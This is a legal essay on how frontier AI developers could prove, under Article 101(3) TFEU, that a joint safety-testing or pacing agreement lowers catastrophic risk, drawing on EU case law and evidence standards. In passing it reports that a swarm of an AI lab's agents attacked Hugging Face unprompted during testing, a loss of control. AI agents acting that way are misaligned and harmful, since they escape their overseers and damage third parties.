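# Proving that a joint AI safety agreement lowers catastrophic risk: the burden of evidence under Article 101(3) TFEU

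## The rule, the agreement and the problem of proof

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's rule against agreements between firms that restrict competition. Its usual targets are price-fixing cartels, but it also applies to agreements with respectable aims. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have begun to discuss such agreements. They might test their models in the same way, hold back the ones that fail, or slow down together while safety research catches up. Article 101 has an exception for restrictive agreements that do enough good, but firms that rely on it must prove that good, which here is a lower chance of catastrophe. How to prove this is partly a question of law and partly one of risk analysis, and no court or competition authority appears to have answered it yet.

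### The rule and its exception

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions of their associations and looser forms of coordination, if these may affect trade between EU countries and have as their object or effect a restriction of competition. One of the Treaty's examples is an agreement to limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". The firms need not be European. In *Wood Pulp* (1988) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the ban to foreign producers who had coordinated the prices they charged European customers, and in *Intel* (2017) it accepted that foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU are enough. A pact signed in California can therefore fall under Article 101 if it governs what Europeans can buy and when.

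A restriction "by object" is one so harmful by its nature that the authority need not show what it did to the market. For any other agreement the authority must show effects: competition is weaker with the agreement, or probably will be, than it would be without it. Good intentions do not save a restriction by object from that label. Irish beef processors found this out in 2008. Their industry had too much capacity, so they arranged for some of them to close and for the rest to pay the leavers. The Court of Justice held that this restricted competition by object, and that the firms could raise the merits of the scheme only under the exception. Brakes on technology can get the same treatment. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces Article 101 at EU level, fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had colluded with Daimler on exhaust-cleaning technology and so avoided competing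 to do better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the affair.)

There is a side door. Since *Wouters* (2002) the Court has let some rules that serve a legitimate public aim escape Article 101(1) altogether, but in December 2023, in the *European Superleague* case, it closed that door to restrictions by object. Firms whose agreement carries the label have to use the exception in Article 101(3), which lawyers call an exemption. It has four conditions, and an agreement must meet them all:

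1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The firms gain no possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

An agreement that breaks Article 101(1) and fails any of the conditions in Article 101(3) is void under Article 101(2), with no need for a prior decision. If a safety agreement is void and one developer abandons it and releases an untested model, the others cannot ask a court to enforce it.

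Under a 1962 regulation, firms could ask for an exemption in advance by notifying their agreement to the Commission, which alone could grant one. Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from 1 May 2004. Firms now decide for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and the Commission, a national competition authority or a national court may disagree years later. Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 places the burden of proving the conditions on the firms.

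Mistakes are expensive because the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous business year. A developer with worldwide sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €4 billion. Anyone who has suffered loss can also sue in a national court, and each participant is normally liable for the whole loss, including its partners' share. The Commission can reassure firms in advance, but they cannot insist that it do so. A 2022 notice lets firms request an informal letter on a novel question, and Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to declare, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement.

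### What AI developers might agree

The mildest kind of cooperation leaves every developer free to build and sell what it likes. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, names joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources as ways for the leading developers, or "labs", to lower catastrophic risk together. Felstead writes about American law, but these activities should also raise little concern under EU competition law, provided the labs share technical information and keep their launch plans to themselves. American agencies drew that line for cybersecurity in 2014. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covers threat signatures and defensive measures, but does not necessarily apply to the pace of development or the timing of releases.

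Common tests go slightly further. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard is normally considered harmless if anyone can help set it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders get access on fair terms. A shared test that labs may use or ignore could meet these conditions.

A common release threshold could not, because everybody has to comply with it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example: once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate of success, its developer must obtain agreed safety certifications before deploying it or developing it further. The labs still compete, but one of them may have to hold back a model it considers ready.

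Agreements on pace go furthest. Holland & Knight discusses agreements that could cap the computing power used for training, restrict the size or structure of training runs, or limit the use of AI to build better AI. Labs could also agree to stop work for a while. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading labs, had floated a coordinated and verified pause, with the warning that antitrust law (the American name for competition law) might prevent it. In EU terms, such a deal limits production, technical development and arguably investment, which covers most of the Treaty's own example.

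Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, sorts these agreements in roughly the same way under Article 101. He distinguishes carefully structured talks on common safety standards, which may be possible if they do not impede entry or expansion by others, from coordination meant to limit output or protect incumbents. The distinction is sensible, but the hard cases fall between the two, because a threshold with an honest safety purpose also limits output while a model is being tested.

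Holland & Knight warns that if a US court classifies a pact as a naked restriction of output, no safety justification is likely to save it. In the EU, by contrast, the courts have accepted since *Matra Hachette* (1994) that any restrictive agreement, however serious the restriction, can in principle qualify for exemption if it meets the four conditions. Firms with a pacing agreement could therefore argue for an exemption in Europe, but they would have to prove that the agreement meets those conditions.

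### The proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination across the world.

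The second step, which includes common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, raises the competition law problem. Amodei conceded that some of this is "legally challenging" without government support, and a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on pace. Miller also reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on the idea within hours.

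There was less agreement that a waiver was needed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But those talks seem to have concerned cooperation on safety, while a joint slowdown is what needs legal cover. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American antitrust agencies, thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the request. Two senators proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems.

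By 21 September, private plaintiffs in the United States had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint does not prove that such an agreement exists, but it shows how soon a public call for coordination can lead to a claim for damages. European subscribers could bring similar claims.

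By November the American argument had settled somewhat. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One objected to any weighing of safety benefits against harm to competition, on the ground that the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* judgment arguably rules it out. In Europe the Treaty provides for a weighing of benefits, so the dispute there is much more about evidence.

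### Reactions in Europe

An American waiver would not bind the Commission or any European court. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noticed that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe, although the EU's AI Act has required much of what the essay recommends since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Firms can hardly claim these measures as benefits of an agreement, because the law already requires them. However, as Huijts points out, the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market, and the July attack came out of such a test.

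Borak (2026) reported in early September, in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, that leading companies wanted industry-led safety standards and more coordination on pace. According to the article, Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented industry practices, developed under government oversight, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

In one official response, on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In another, on 17 September, Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, Perlman (2026) reported. An authority could also take the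 view that competition makes AI safer, for example because developers compete for customers who want reliable products. Firms would then have to defend even their premise that rivalry makes AI more dangerous.

A government that wants slower development can still forbid competitors to arrange it among themselves, and a speech by the Commission's president does not exempt them from Article 101. Legislation would be simpler, because Article 101 covers only what firms decide for themselves. If an EU law ordered a delay and left firms no choice, they would need no exemption for obeying it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a statute that would include speed limits.

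No such law exists in the EU, and the Commission does not appear to have issued any guidance on AI safety agreements as of early December 2026. The disputes that Bologa (2026) described in *AI Antitrust* on 1 December are about market power, above all Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Developers who want to cooperate in Europe have to rely on the general rules and their own judgement.

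### An invented agreement, and what its members would have to prove

In a fictional example, the five developers with the largest EU sales of frontier models agree that none of them will release a new model until it has passed a common set of tests. The tests measure how well the model's safeguards against biological misuse stop people from getting its help to make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Testing delays each release by three months on average. The agreement imposes no other limits, so each firm can still train what it likes, set its own prices and keep selling its existing models.

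An authority could easily describe the harm. Customers wait three months longer for each better model, and a lab that could have released earlier than its rivals loses part of the reward for doing so. The authority might call this a restriction by object, citing the 2021 car makers' case as precedent. The five labs would reply that they had agreed a safety standard and that the delay is a side effect, so the authority must show effects on the market. Given the labs' share of sales, it probably could. Either way, the labs would have to show a benefit under Article 101(3).

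Ordinary benefits can be measured. If two manufacturers share a factory and their costs fall, the saving appears in their accounts, and if a joint design saves electricity, a meter can record it. The five developers would claim that their agreement has made a mass-casualty attack with the help of their models less likely. There were no such attacks before the agreement, and after a year of testing there will very probably still have been none. That record would be the same if the agreement had halved the risk, had no effect, or slightly increased the risk by keeping useful defensive tools off the market.

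Near misses provide only a little evidence. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a lab can lose control of its agents, but it was a different kind of danger, and Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He also writes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He may well be right, but an authority would want to know how much lower the risk becomes, compared with what, and on what evidence. The five developers would have to answer those questions about a disaster that has never happened.

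## Who must prove the benefit, and how firmly

If the Commission challenged the five developers' common tests, it would not have to show that the tests were useless. Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 divides the work between the two sides. Anyone who alleges that an agreement infringes Article 101(1) must prove it, whether that is a competition authority or a subscriber suing for damages. Firms that claim the benefit of Article 101(3) must prove that they meet its conditions. The rule covers national proceedings as well as the EU's own, so it would be the same before the Commission in Brussels, the German competition authority in Bonn or a court in Madrid. (A renumbering of the treaties in 2009 turned Article 81 into Article 101, which is why older judgments and articles speak of 81(1) and 81(3).)

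The division of the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. An authority may well finish its investigation without knowing whether three months of testing made a biological attack less likely, in which case the developers lose. But if a judge is unsure whether the delay weakened competition, the developers win, because the EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in competition cases.

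The first stage, deciding whether the agreement restricts competition, may be short. If the authority can classify the agreement as a restriction by object, the dispute soon turns to the safety benefits. If it has to prove anticompetitive effects instead, the developers have a chance of winning before those benefits are examined.

### Two burdens, one of which moves

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a European Union note for the OECD, distinguishes them. The legal burden is the duty to persuade, and it stays with the same party throughout. The evidential burden is the duty to produce evidence at a given stage, and it can pass from one party to the other.

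In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cartel among European cement makers, the Court of Justice set out the same division of the burden of proof as Article 2 (paragraph 78). It added that one party's evidence may require the other to offer an explanation or justification. If none comes, the court may conclude that the first party has discharged its burden (paragraph 79).

Suppose the five developers submit test records showing that, before the agreement, users could trick three of their models into explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and that afterwards they could trick none. The developers add statements from biosecurity specialists on why such help matters. The authority must now answer this evidence rather than just call the claim speculative. It might show that the AI Act would have forced the same repairs, or that a free model from outside the group offers the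 same help. The developers must then respond. If the authority has no useful answer, it risks a finding that the developers have proved their point. If the matter is still open after both sides have made their full case, the developers lose, because they bear the legal burden throughout.

The same mechanism can help an authority. Lundbeck, a Danish drug company, had paid makers of cheaper generic medicines to stay out of its market. The Commission produced evidence of a significant probability that Lundbeck's patents could not have kept one of these makers, Arrow, from entering successfully. Lundbeck failed to cast enough doubt on this, and then complained that the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, had reversed the burden of proof. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected the complaint, holding that the burden had stayed with the Commission, which had met it.

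No court has set how much evidence is needed to shift the evidential burden to the other side. The best guide for a firm seeking an exemption is a long dispute over the price of asthma medicines.

### GlaxoSmithKline and the money for research

In the 1990s Spain capped the prices of medicines that its public health system paid for, while British prices were higher. Spanish wholesalers could profit by buying a drug at the Spanish price and selling it in Britain, which is known as parallel trade. To stop this, Glaxo Wellcome, soon to become part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), introduced new conditions of sale for 82 medicines in March 1998. Wholesalers paid the capped price if the medicine stayed in Spain under public funding, and a higher price if they exported it. The Court of First Instance recorded in *GlaxoSmithKline Services v Commission* (2006) that GSK regarded eight of the 82 as prime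 candidates for parallel trade, five of them asthma drugs.

GSK notified the conditions to the Commission, as the old regulation allowed, and asked for clearance or an exemption. For the exemption, it argued that parallel trade reduced its revenue, that lower revenue meant less research, and that less research meant fewer new medicines. It concluded that limiting parallel trade would eventually make patients everywhere better off.

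GSK's claim is partly like the one that AI developers would make. In both cases the restriction comes first, and any benefit comes later, through a causal chain that nobody can observe in full. But GSK had more evidence. It could at least measure the first step, because the scheme earned it an extra £13 million in the few months that it ran. Drug companies also have decades of accounts that show what they spend on research and what it produces. The five developers would have no comparable record of disasters and near-disasters.

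GSK supported its claim with economic studies. Spanish exporters, who wanted the Commission to refuse, submitted two studies by Professors Corchón and Marín on parallel imports and social welfare. GSK replied with two more, one from the consultancy Frontier Economics and one by Professor Rey. GSK's evidence was essentially that drug companies pay for research out of their sales, and that charging different prices in different countries brings in more money for it.

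The Commission refused GSK an exemption in May 2001. Junod's *An End to Parallel Imports of Medicines* sets out the Commission's reasons and largely agrees with them. Extra profit cannot be enough, or every restrictive agreement by a firm that does research would pass the first condition of Article 101(3). A company can also use extra profit to raise its dividend or pay its managers more, instead of spending it on research. The price gap was also partly due to the pound's rise of about 30% against the peseta. Because the Commission found that GSK had not proved any technical progress, it saw no need to properly assess the other three conditions.

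In September 2006 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the refusal. The court said in its press release (Court of First Instance, 2006) that the Commission had not examined thoroughly enough whether the scheme might help to finance innovation, which is central to the drug industry. The Commission had also not considered all the relevant economic evidence or given enough support for its conclusions. The judges were harsher in the judgment, writing that the Commission had confined itself to "fragmentary" observations of limited relevance or value instead of addressing how drug companies finance research and how parallel trade affects that financing.

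Under *Aalborg Portland*, GSK's studies had shifted the evidential burden to the Commission, whose reply was too thin to shift it back. Junod thinks the court asked too much. The Commission had given its reasons over some sixteen paragraphs, and if those were not enough, she argues, only economic experts could ever decide whether an agreement meets Article 101(3). She also points out that GSK's reasoning would excuse a price-fixing cartel that spent its profits on research. This objection to GSK's claim is hard to answer, but it is a weaker objection to the judgment, because the court never endorsed the claim and left the Commission free to refuse the exemption again for better reasons.

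Both sides appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled in October 2009. It held, against GSK, that an agreement meant to limit parallel trade restricts competition by object, even if nobody has shown that it makes consumers worse off. It also held that the Commission should have fully examined the exemption claim. So an authority must properly examine the evidence of benefits even when an agreement restricts competition by object, which would matter to AI developers if their agreement on pace were classified that way.

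The Court also said, in general terms, that a firm seeking an exemption must support its case with "convincing arguments and evidence". Under paragraph 92, the benefit must consist of "appreciable objective advantages" that make up for the harm to competition, and advantages to the parties' own business do not automatically count. Five labs defending a safety agreement could rely on a lower risk to the public, but not on their own relief from the pressure to release quickly.

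Paragraphs 93 to 95 concern future benefits. The Commission had complained on appeal that the lower court was too lenient because it accepted a probability that gains might occur. The Court of Justice saw no error. Since an exemption may call for a prospective analysis, the Commission need only be convinced, on the arguments and evidence it has, that the advantage is "sufficiently likely". An authority may therefore ask whether the agreement seems more likely than not to bring appreciable advantages. This means that a firm with a safety agreement does not have to wait for the benefit to materialise before relying on it.

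### What the case never settled

After the 2009 judgment the Commission should have re-examined GSK's request for an exemption, but it never did. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision rejecting the complaint* (2014), GSK withdrew the request on 26 January 2010, citing the two judgments and the years that had passed without the scheme in operation. Once the request was withdrawn, the Commission had no duty to decide on it. An association of parallel traders still pressed the Commission to rule on its old complaint. In the 2014 decision the Commission refused, on the grounds that GSK's conduct had ended in October 1998, that it had no lasting effects and that national courts and authorities could deal with the issues. The General Court upheld that refusal in September 2018, according to Robert (2018), *EU General Court Confirms European Commission's Discretion to Dismiss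 Dual-Pricing Complaint*.

More than twenty years after GSK's notification, neither the Commission nor the EU courts had accepted that limiting parallel trade pays for new medicines. Firms sometimes cite the case as if it had established this. The courts did accept that the claim deserved a serious answer, and that a probable future benefit can be enough. The Commission's 2004 guidelines treat the argument that higher profits lead to more research as normally too indirect to count, since directness is part of what they require of a verifiable benefit. The 2009 judgment didn't reject that view.

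Annulment would help firms more today than it helped GSK. GSK had applied for an exemption, and annulment only required the Commission to reconsider its refusal. Under Regulation 1/2003 firms no longer apply for exemptions, so the issue would arise in a Commission decision finding an infringement and probably imposing a fine. If the Commission dismissed serious evidence of a safety benefit without properly considering it, the General Court could annul the finding and the fine with it. The Commission could start again, but a small team of officials that had lost a case about biosecurity might be reluctant to do so. Developers therefore have a practical reason to give the Commission detailed evidence early, even if they doubt that it will be convinced.

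### How likely is "sufficiently likely"?

Judges in common law countries usually describe the standard of proof as a probability. Civil claims must be proved on the balance of probabilities and criminal charges beyond reasonable doubt. The EU courts mostly follow the continental tradition, in which the test is whether the evidence has convinced the judge. To establish an infringement, the Commission needs serious, precise and consistent evidence that, taken as a whole, supports a "firm conviction" that the infringement took place, but no rule specifies how strong that conviction must be.

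For benefits under Article 101(3), the European Union took "sufficiently likely" to mean more likely than not in its note to the OECD, while keeping conviction as the overall standard. Nicolas Petit had already put the threshold at 51 to 49 in *Tougher Article 81(1) EC, Laxer Article 81(3) EC* (2009), a Chillin'Competition blog post written within days of the judgment. He thought the conditions for an exemption were almost impossible to meet under the Commission's guidelines and that the Court had relaxed them to some extent.

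The reading has a good basis in paragraph 94, where the Court weighed the likelihood that the advantages would arise against the likelihood that they wouldn't. But the EU's officials were less sure about the standard of proof in general. They conceded that the courts' mixture of conviction and probability leaves some uncertainty, and that a judge's firm conviction is hard to translate into a practical measure. No EU court has written that 51% is enough for an exemption or explained how to tell 51% from 49%.

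In paragraph 93, the Court combined conviction with probability by requiring the decision-maker to be convinced that the advantage is likely enough. Someone can be convinced that a fair die will probably land on four or lower without knowing what it will show. Likewise, the developers would not have to convince an authority that their tests will stop an attack, but they would have to convince it that their estimate of the odds is sound. This is harder than with a die, because the odds of a fair die are already known. It is harder still to say what "more likely than not" means when the advantage is itself a smaller chance of catastrophe.

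### The comparison with mergers

In merger control, authorities have to forecast a deal's effects before it happens. The leading case is *CK Telecoms*. The owner of the British mobile network Three wanted to buy its rival O2, and the Commission prohibited the deal. In 2020 the General Court annulled the prohibition because the Commission had not shown "with a strong probability" that the merger would significantly impede effective competition. In 2023 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that the Commission only has to show that such harm is more likely than not, on a sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence. The Court relied partly on the wording of the Merger Regulation and partly on the fact that predictions cannot meet a particularly high standard of proof.

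The threshold is much the same for an authority that predicts harm from a merger as for firms that predict a benefit from an agreement. But under Article 101(3) the firms lose if the evidence is balanced, whereas the Merger Regulation contains no presumption for or against a merger, and the Commission has to justify its decision either way. The language in *CK Telecoms* that may appeal to developers describes what the Commission must prove. Merging companies that claim efficiencies have to prove them themselves.

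In *CK Telecoms*, the Court rejected the argument that the Commission should take efficiencies into account without being asked because every merger produces some. It held that this would amount to a presumption in the companies' favour and reverse the burden of proof. AI developers might similarly argue that any agreement to test more carefully must make the world at least a little safer. That argument would probably fail too. Testing can miss the danger, create false confidence, or delay a model that would have helped defend against attacks, and the developers would have to show that their testing did none of these things enough to cancel the gain.

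The courts sensibly put the burden on companies because companies have the information. In *Deutsche Börse* (2015), about a merger of stock exchanges, the General Court noted that the merging parties hold the relevant facts about efficiencies. AI labs likewise hold much of what an authority would want to know about frontier models, including test results, incident logs and records of what their safeguards blocked. But this reasoning fails at the last step of the proof, because nobody at a lab knows how many people are trying to make a pathogen, or how many of them would give up without a chatbot's help. Intelligence services might know a little more, but they are unlikely to share it with either side.

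Firms should also expect the Commission to follow its practice in merger cases, where it often turns to third-party statements and the companies' internal documents when the economic evidence conflicts. A message in which a manager welcomed the testing period as a chance to protect sales of the old model would badly damage the five developers' case. Safety staff who had asked for longer tests before an agreement was in prospect would be among the developers' best witnesses.

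A forecast is also easier to accept when no other evidence is available. Competition authorities normally examine agreements that are already in force, although they judge them from the standpoint of the time when the firms acted. An authority that opened a case in the first month of the testing agreement would have to rely on predictions, but in the fourth year it would expect records of what the tests had found. Those records would not show how many attacks had been prevented, but developers who had kept none would find it hard to explain why.

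### National courts and the Visa and Mastercard case

The account above covers proceedings before the Commission and the EU courts. A subscriber who wants compensation goes to a national court, and recital 5 of Regulation 1/2003 preserves national rules on the standard of proof as long as they are compatible with the general principles of EU law. The conditions of Article 101(3) and the allocation of the burden are the same everywhere, but the required degree of certainty can differ. A German civil judge normally has to reach a personal conviction strong enough to silence reasonable doubts, while an Irish judge asks whether the fact is more probable than not. The same five developers could therefore, in theory, defend the same agreement with the same evidence and win in Ireland but lose in Germany.

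The size of the difference depends on whether "sufficiently likely" is part of the standard of proof or part of the condition the firms must prove. If it is part of the standard, national rules may displace it. If it is part of what Article 101(3) requires, every court in the EU must apply it, and the German judge would have to be convinced only that the benefit is sufficiently likely. The second reading fits the wording of paragraph 93 better and would keep the exemption more uniform across the EU. However, the 2009 judgment's discussion of exemption does not mention national courts, because GSK's dispute was with the Commission.

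The UK Supreme Court gave the fullest treatment of exemption evidence by a national court in *Sainsbury's v Visa and Mastercard* (2020). When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank and recovers it from the shop. Visa and Mastercard set the default level of these fees, and several large retailers sued them for damages under Article 101. Visa relied on Article 101(3) in its defence, arguing that the fees gave banks money to promote cards, that more people therefore paid by card, and that shops saved money because cards cost less to handle than cash.

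The theory is reasonable, and some economists believe it, but the trial judge found that Visa hadn't produced the evidence to support it. The Supreme Court rejected Visa's complaint that the lower courts had held it to a higher standard than the ordinary balance of probabilities. It confirmed that the ordinary standard applies, but held that a firm needs cogent factual and empirical evidence to meet it, and that economic theory alone is not enough. Visa had to prove as matters of fact that banks spent the fees on promoting cards, that customers changed their habits in response, and that shops saved more than they paid.

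The judgment doesn't bind EU courts, and the UK no longer applies EU competition rules. But the judges were applying Article 101, and their approach would suit most courts faced with a theoretical argument. The argument for common tests is also mostly theoretical at present. In theory, tests reveal weak safeguards, developers strengthen them, fewer people get dangerous help, and fewer attacks follow. A developer could prove the first two steps from its own files. Proving the third would require experiments that compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Nobody has direct evidence for the fourth.

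A long chain of this kind can fail the balance of probabilities even when each step passes. If each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. English judges often avoid this problem with past events by treating a fact as certain once it has passed the threshold, but that convention works badly for predictions. If an authority asked, as the Court of Justice did, whether the advantage itself is more likely than not, it could fairly multiply the probabilities. A firm with a long causal argument therefore needs very strong evidence for each step, or several independent ways in which its agreement could reduce the risk.

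### Will the rules change?

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which was built for investigations on paper. It began on 10 July 2025, after an evaluation the year before, and consulted the public until October. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), whose staff paper appeared in May, described the revision as still under way. It listed the subjects of a December 2025 meeting with interested parties as evidence gathering, cooperation with national authorities, complaints, access to the file, and decision-making. Neither Article 2 nor the standard of proof was on the list. The Council, made up of the member states' governments, would have to approve any change to the regulation.

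Firms unsure of their legal position can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter before they start. The Commission issued the first two in 2025. One concerned a plan to jointly buy electric container-handling equipment for ports and set minimum technical specifications for it. The other concerned a group of firms in the car industry that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. Neither case is close to frontier AI, but joint minimum specifications are somewhat similar to common safety tests. A letter would not relieve AI developers of their burden of proof, since they would have to supply the facts it relied on, and a national court could still disagree with it.

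The Commission can already suspend conduct in urgent cases once it has found an infringement at first sight, but it considers the procedure cumbersome and has been consulting on it as part of the revision. A quicker procedure would make it easier to stop an agreement on pace long before anyone had weighed the evidence of its benefits. In practice, a suspension can end an agreement permanently. The Spanish competition authority ordered GSK to suspend its pricing scheme after seven months, and the company never brought it back, although both EU courts later agreed that the Commission had not properly examined its case for an exemption.

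## What makes a claimed benefit verifiable

No authority could check the claim "Our agreement makes AI safer", because nobody could say what evidence would confirm or refute it. In April 2004, days before firms had to start judging their own agreements, the Commission explained what makes a claim checkable. It added advice on environmental agreements in 2023 and proposed new guidelines on the benefits of mergers in 2026. The EU courts have written less about the form of a claim, but they have rejected big claims backed by thin evidence.

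### The four points of 2004

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), firms must back each claimed benefit with enough evidence for the decision-maker to verify four things:

1. the nature of the benefit
2. the link between the benefit and the agreement
3. how likely the benefit is, and how large
4. how and when the firms will achieve it

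The Commission rejects claims that lack this support. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission has committed to following them, so a developer preparing a defence would be unwise to ignore them.

The authority checks that a benefit is objective by looking at its nature, as the Court of Justice also required in GSK's case. The Commission describes a cartel that cuts output and so spends less on production. The saving is real, but it does not count because it only raises the members' profits. If the five developers in the example released fewer models and spent less on marketing them, those savings would not count either.

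The Commission also dismisses any claim that an agreement ensures fair conditions of competition, because it regards ensuring them as a job for legislators. A common argument for agreements on pace is that a careful lab should not lose customers to a careless one. The developers could still use this argument to explain why they had to act together, but they could not present it as the benefit.

Article 101(3) does not mention public safety, and the Commission considers wider Treaty goals only if they fit within the article's four conditions. The developers would therefore do best to describe the benefit as a better product. A model that resists misuse is a better product in roughly the way that a car with good brakes is, even though the brakes also protect pedestrians.

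The link between benefit and agreement must normally be direct. A licence that lets a manufacturer make a new product has a direct benefit, unlike GSK's plan to fund research from higher profits. The European Commission adds that benefits generally come from firms combining their assets to do something better than they could alone. Common tests fit this description if the developers pool their methods and biosecurity specialists, because each firm then gets a better test than it could have built itself.

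The three-month delay fits less well because waiting doesn't combine anything. The developers would have to show which weaknesses the testers found during the delay and which of these the engineers repaired before release. They might also argue that slower releases ease commercial pressure, so people take more care. That may be true, but the argument resembles GSK's about profits and research, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

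The Commission asks for more evidence of likelihood and size when firms claim cost savings. They must calculate or estimate the savings as accurately as reasonably possible and explain their method. Firms that claim better products or other qualitative benefits must describe in detail what the benefit is and why it is an objective economic gain. Read literally, this means the developers need not put a number on safety. But the authority must later weigh the benefit against the harm, and it will struggle to weigh a benefit of unknown size against a three-month wait for every customer.

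Firms whose agreement is not yet fully in operation must also justify their forecast of when the benefit will become significant. The developers could say that protection begins with the first model to pass the tests. It would then grow slowly, because the agreement lets them keep selling older, untested models, which an attacker can use for as long as they remain on the market.

### Three claims about the same agreement

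The developers could claim that their agreement improves test results, reduces incidents or lowers the chance of disaster. An authority can check test results now and incident numbers after some years, but for the chance of disaster it can only examine an estimate.

Suppose that outside testers obtained dangerous biological help in 45 of 1,000 attempts on models released before the agreement, and in none of 1,000 attempts on models released afterwards. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, so the agreement seems to have cut the success rate by a factor of about fifteen or more. An authority could check these results by repeating the tests.

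The authority could still object that three successful attacks in a thousand attempts is a lot for a model with millions of users, and that real attackers may be more patient or inventive than the testers. The engineers may also have blocked little beyond the particular questions in the test. The developers could address this last concern by letting an independent body keep part of the test secret. Even then, they would have proved only that the safeguards are better, and the authority could ask why that justifies making customers wait three months.

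Incidents are closer to what the public cares about. The developers could count the confirmed cases in which a user got dangerous biological help despite the safeguards. Such cases ought to be rare, and a small count can change considerably by chance. Suppose there were 12 in the year before the agreement and 7 in the year after. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 18% of the time. The count also depends on how hard the developers look, so an agreement that improved monitoring could raise it for a year or two while the models became safer. Growing use would raise it as well. The developers would need to define an incident in advance, report cases per million requests, and collect several years of data.

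Nobody can directly observe a reduction in catastrophic risk. An outsider can check the evidence behind an estimate of that reduction and the reasoning from one to the other, including assumptions about what the labs would have done without an agreement, but cannot check the estimate against an observed result. The most important claimed benefit is therefore the hardest to verify. The developers should still claim it, because better test scores alone may not justify the delay. They should present test results and incident counts as evidence for it, and state which parts of the estimate rest on judgement rather than measurement.

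### Benefits to society under the 2023 guidelines

The European Commission has already faced a version of this problem with pollution, where the benefit of reducing it goes to society at large and may take years to appear. The sustainability chapter of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) deals with competitors who agree, for example, to phase out a dirty technology. The Commission didn't write the chapter for AI, although it counts more resilient infrastructure among the possible benefits. The chapter's lenient rules on common standards also don't apply to agreements that limit the members' output. Developers could use the chapter as an analogy but could not assume that it covers them.

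The Commission says benefits "cannot simply be assumed" and must be "objective, concrete and verifiable". For example, firms that claim to reduce water contamination must explain exactly how their agreement does so and estimate by how much, which is less demanding than measuring the reduction. The five developers would similarly have to explain how their tests prevent users from getting dangerous help and estimate the effect.

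The European Commission sets four requirements for benefits to society, which it calls collective benefits. First, firms must describe the benefit clearly and provide evidence that it has occurred or is likely to occur. Second, they must define who gains. Third, they must show that the customers in the affected market belong to that group or largely overlap with it. Fourth, those customers' share of the gain, together with any other benefits they receive, must outweigh the harm they suffer.

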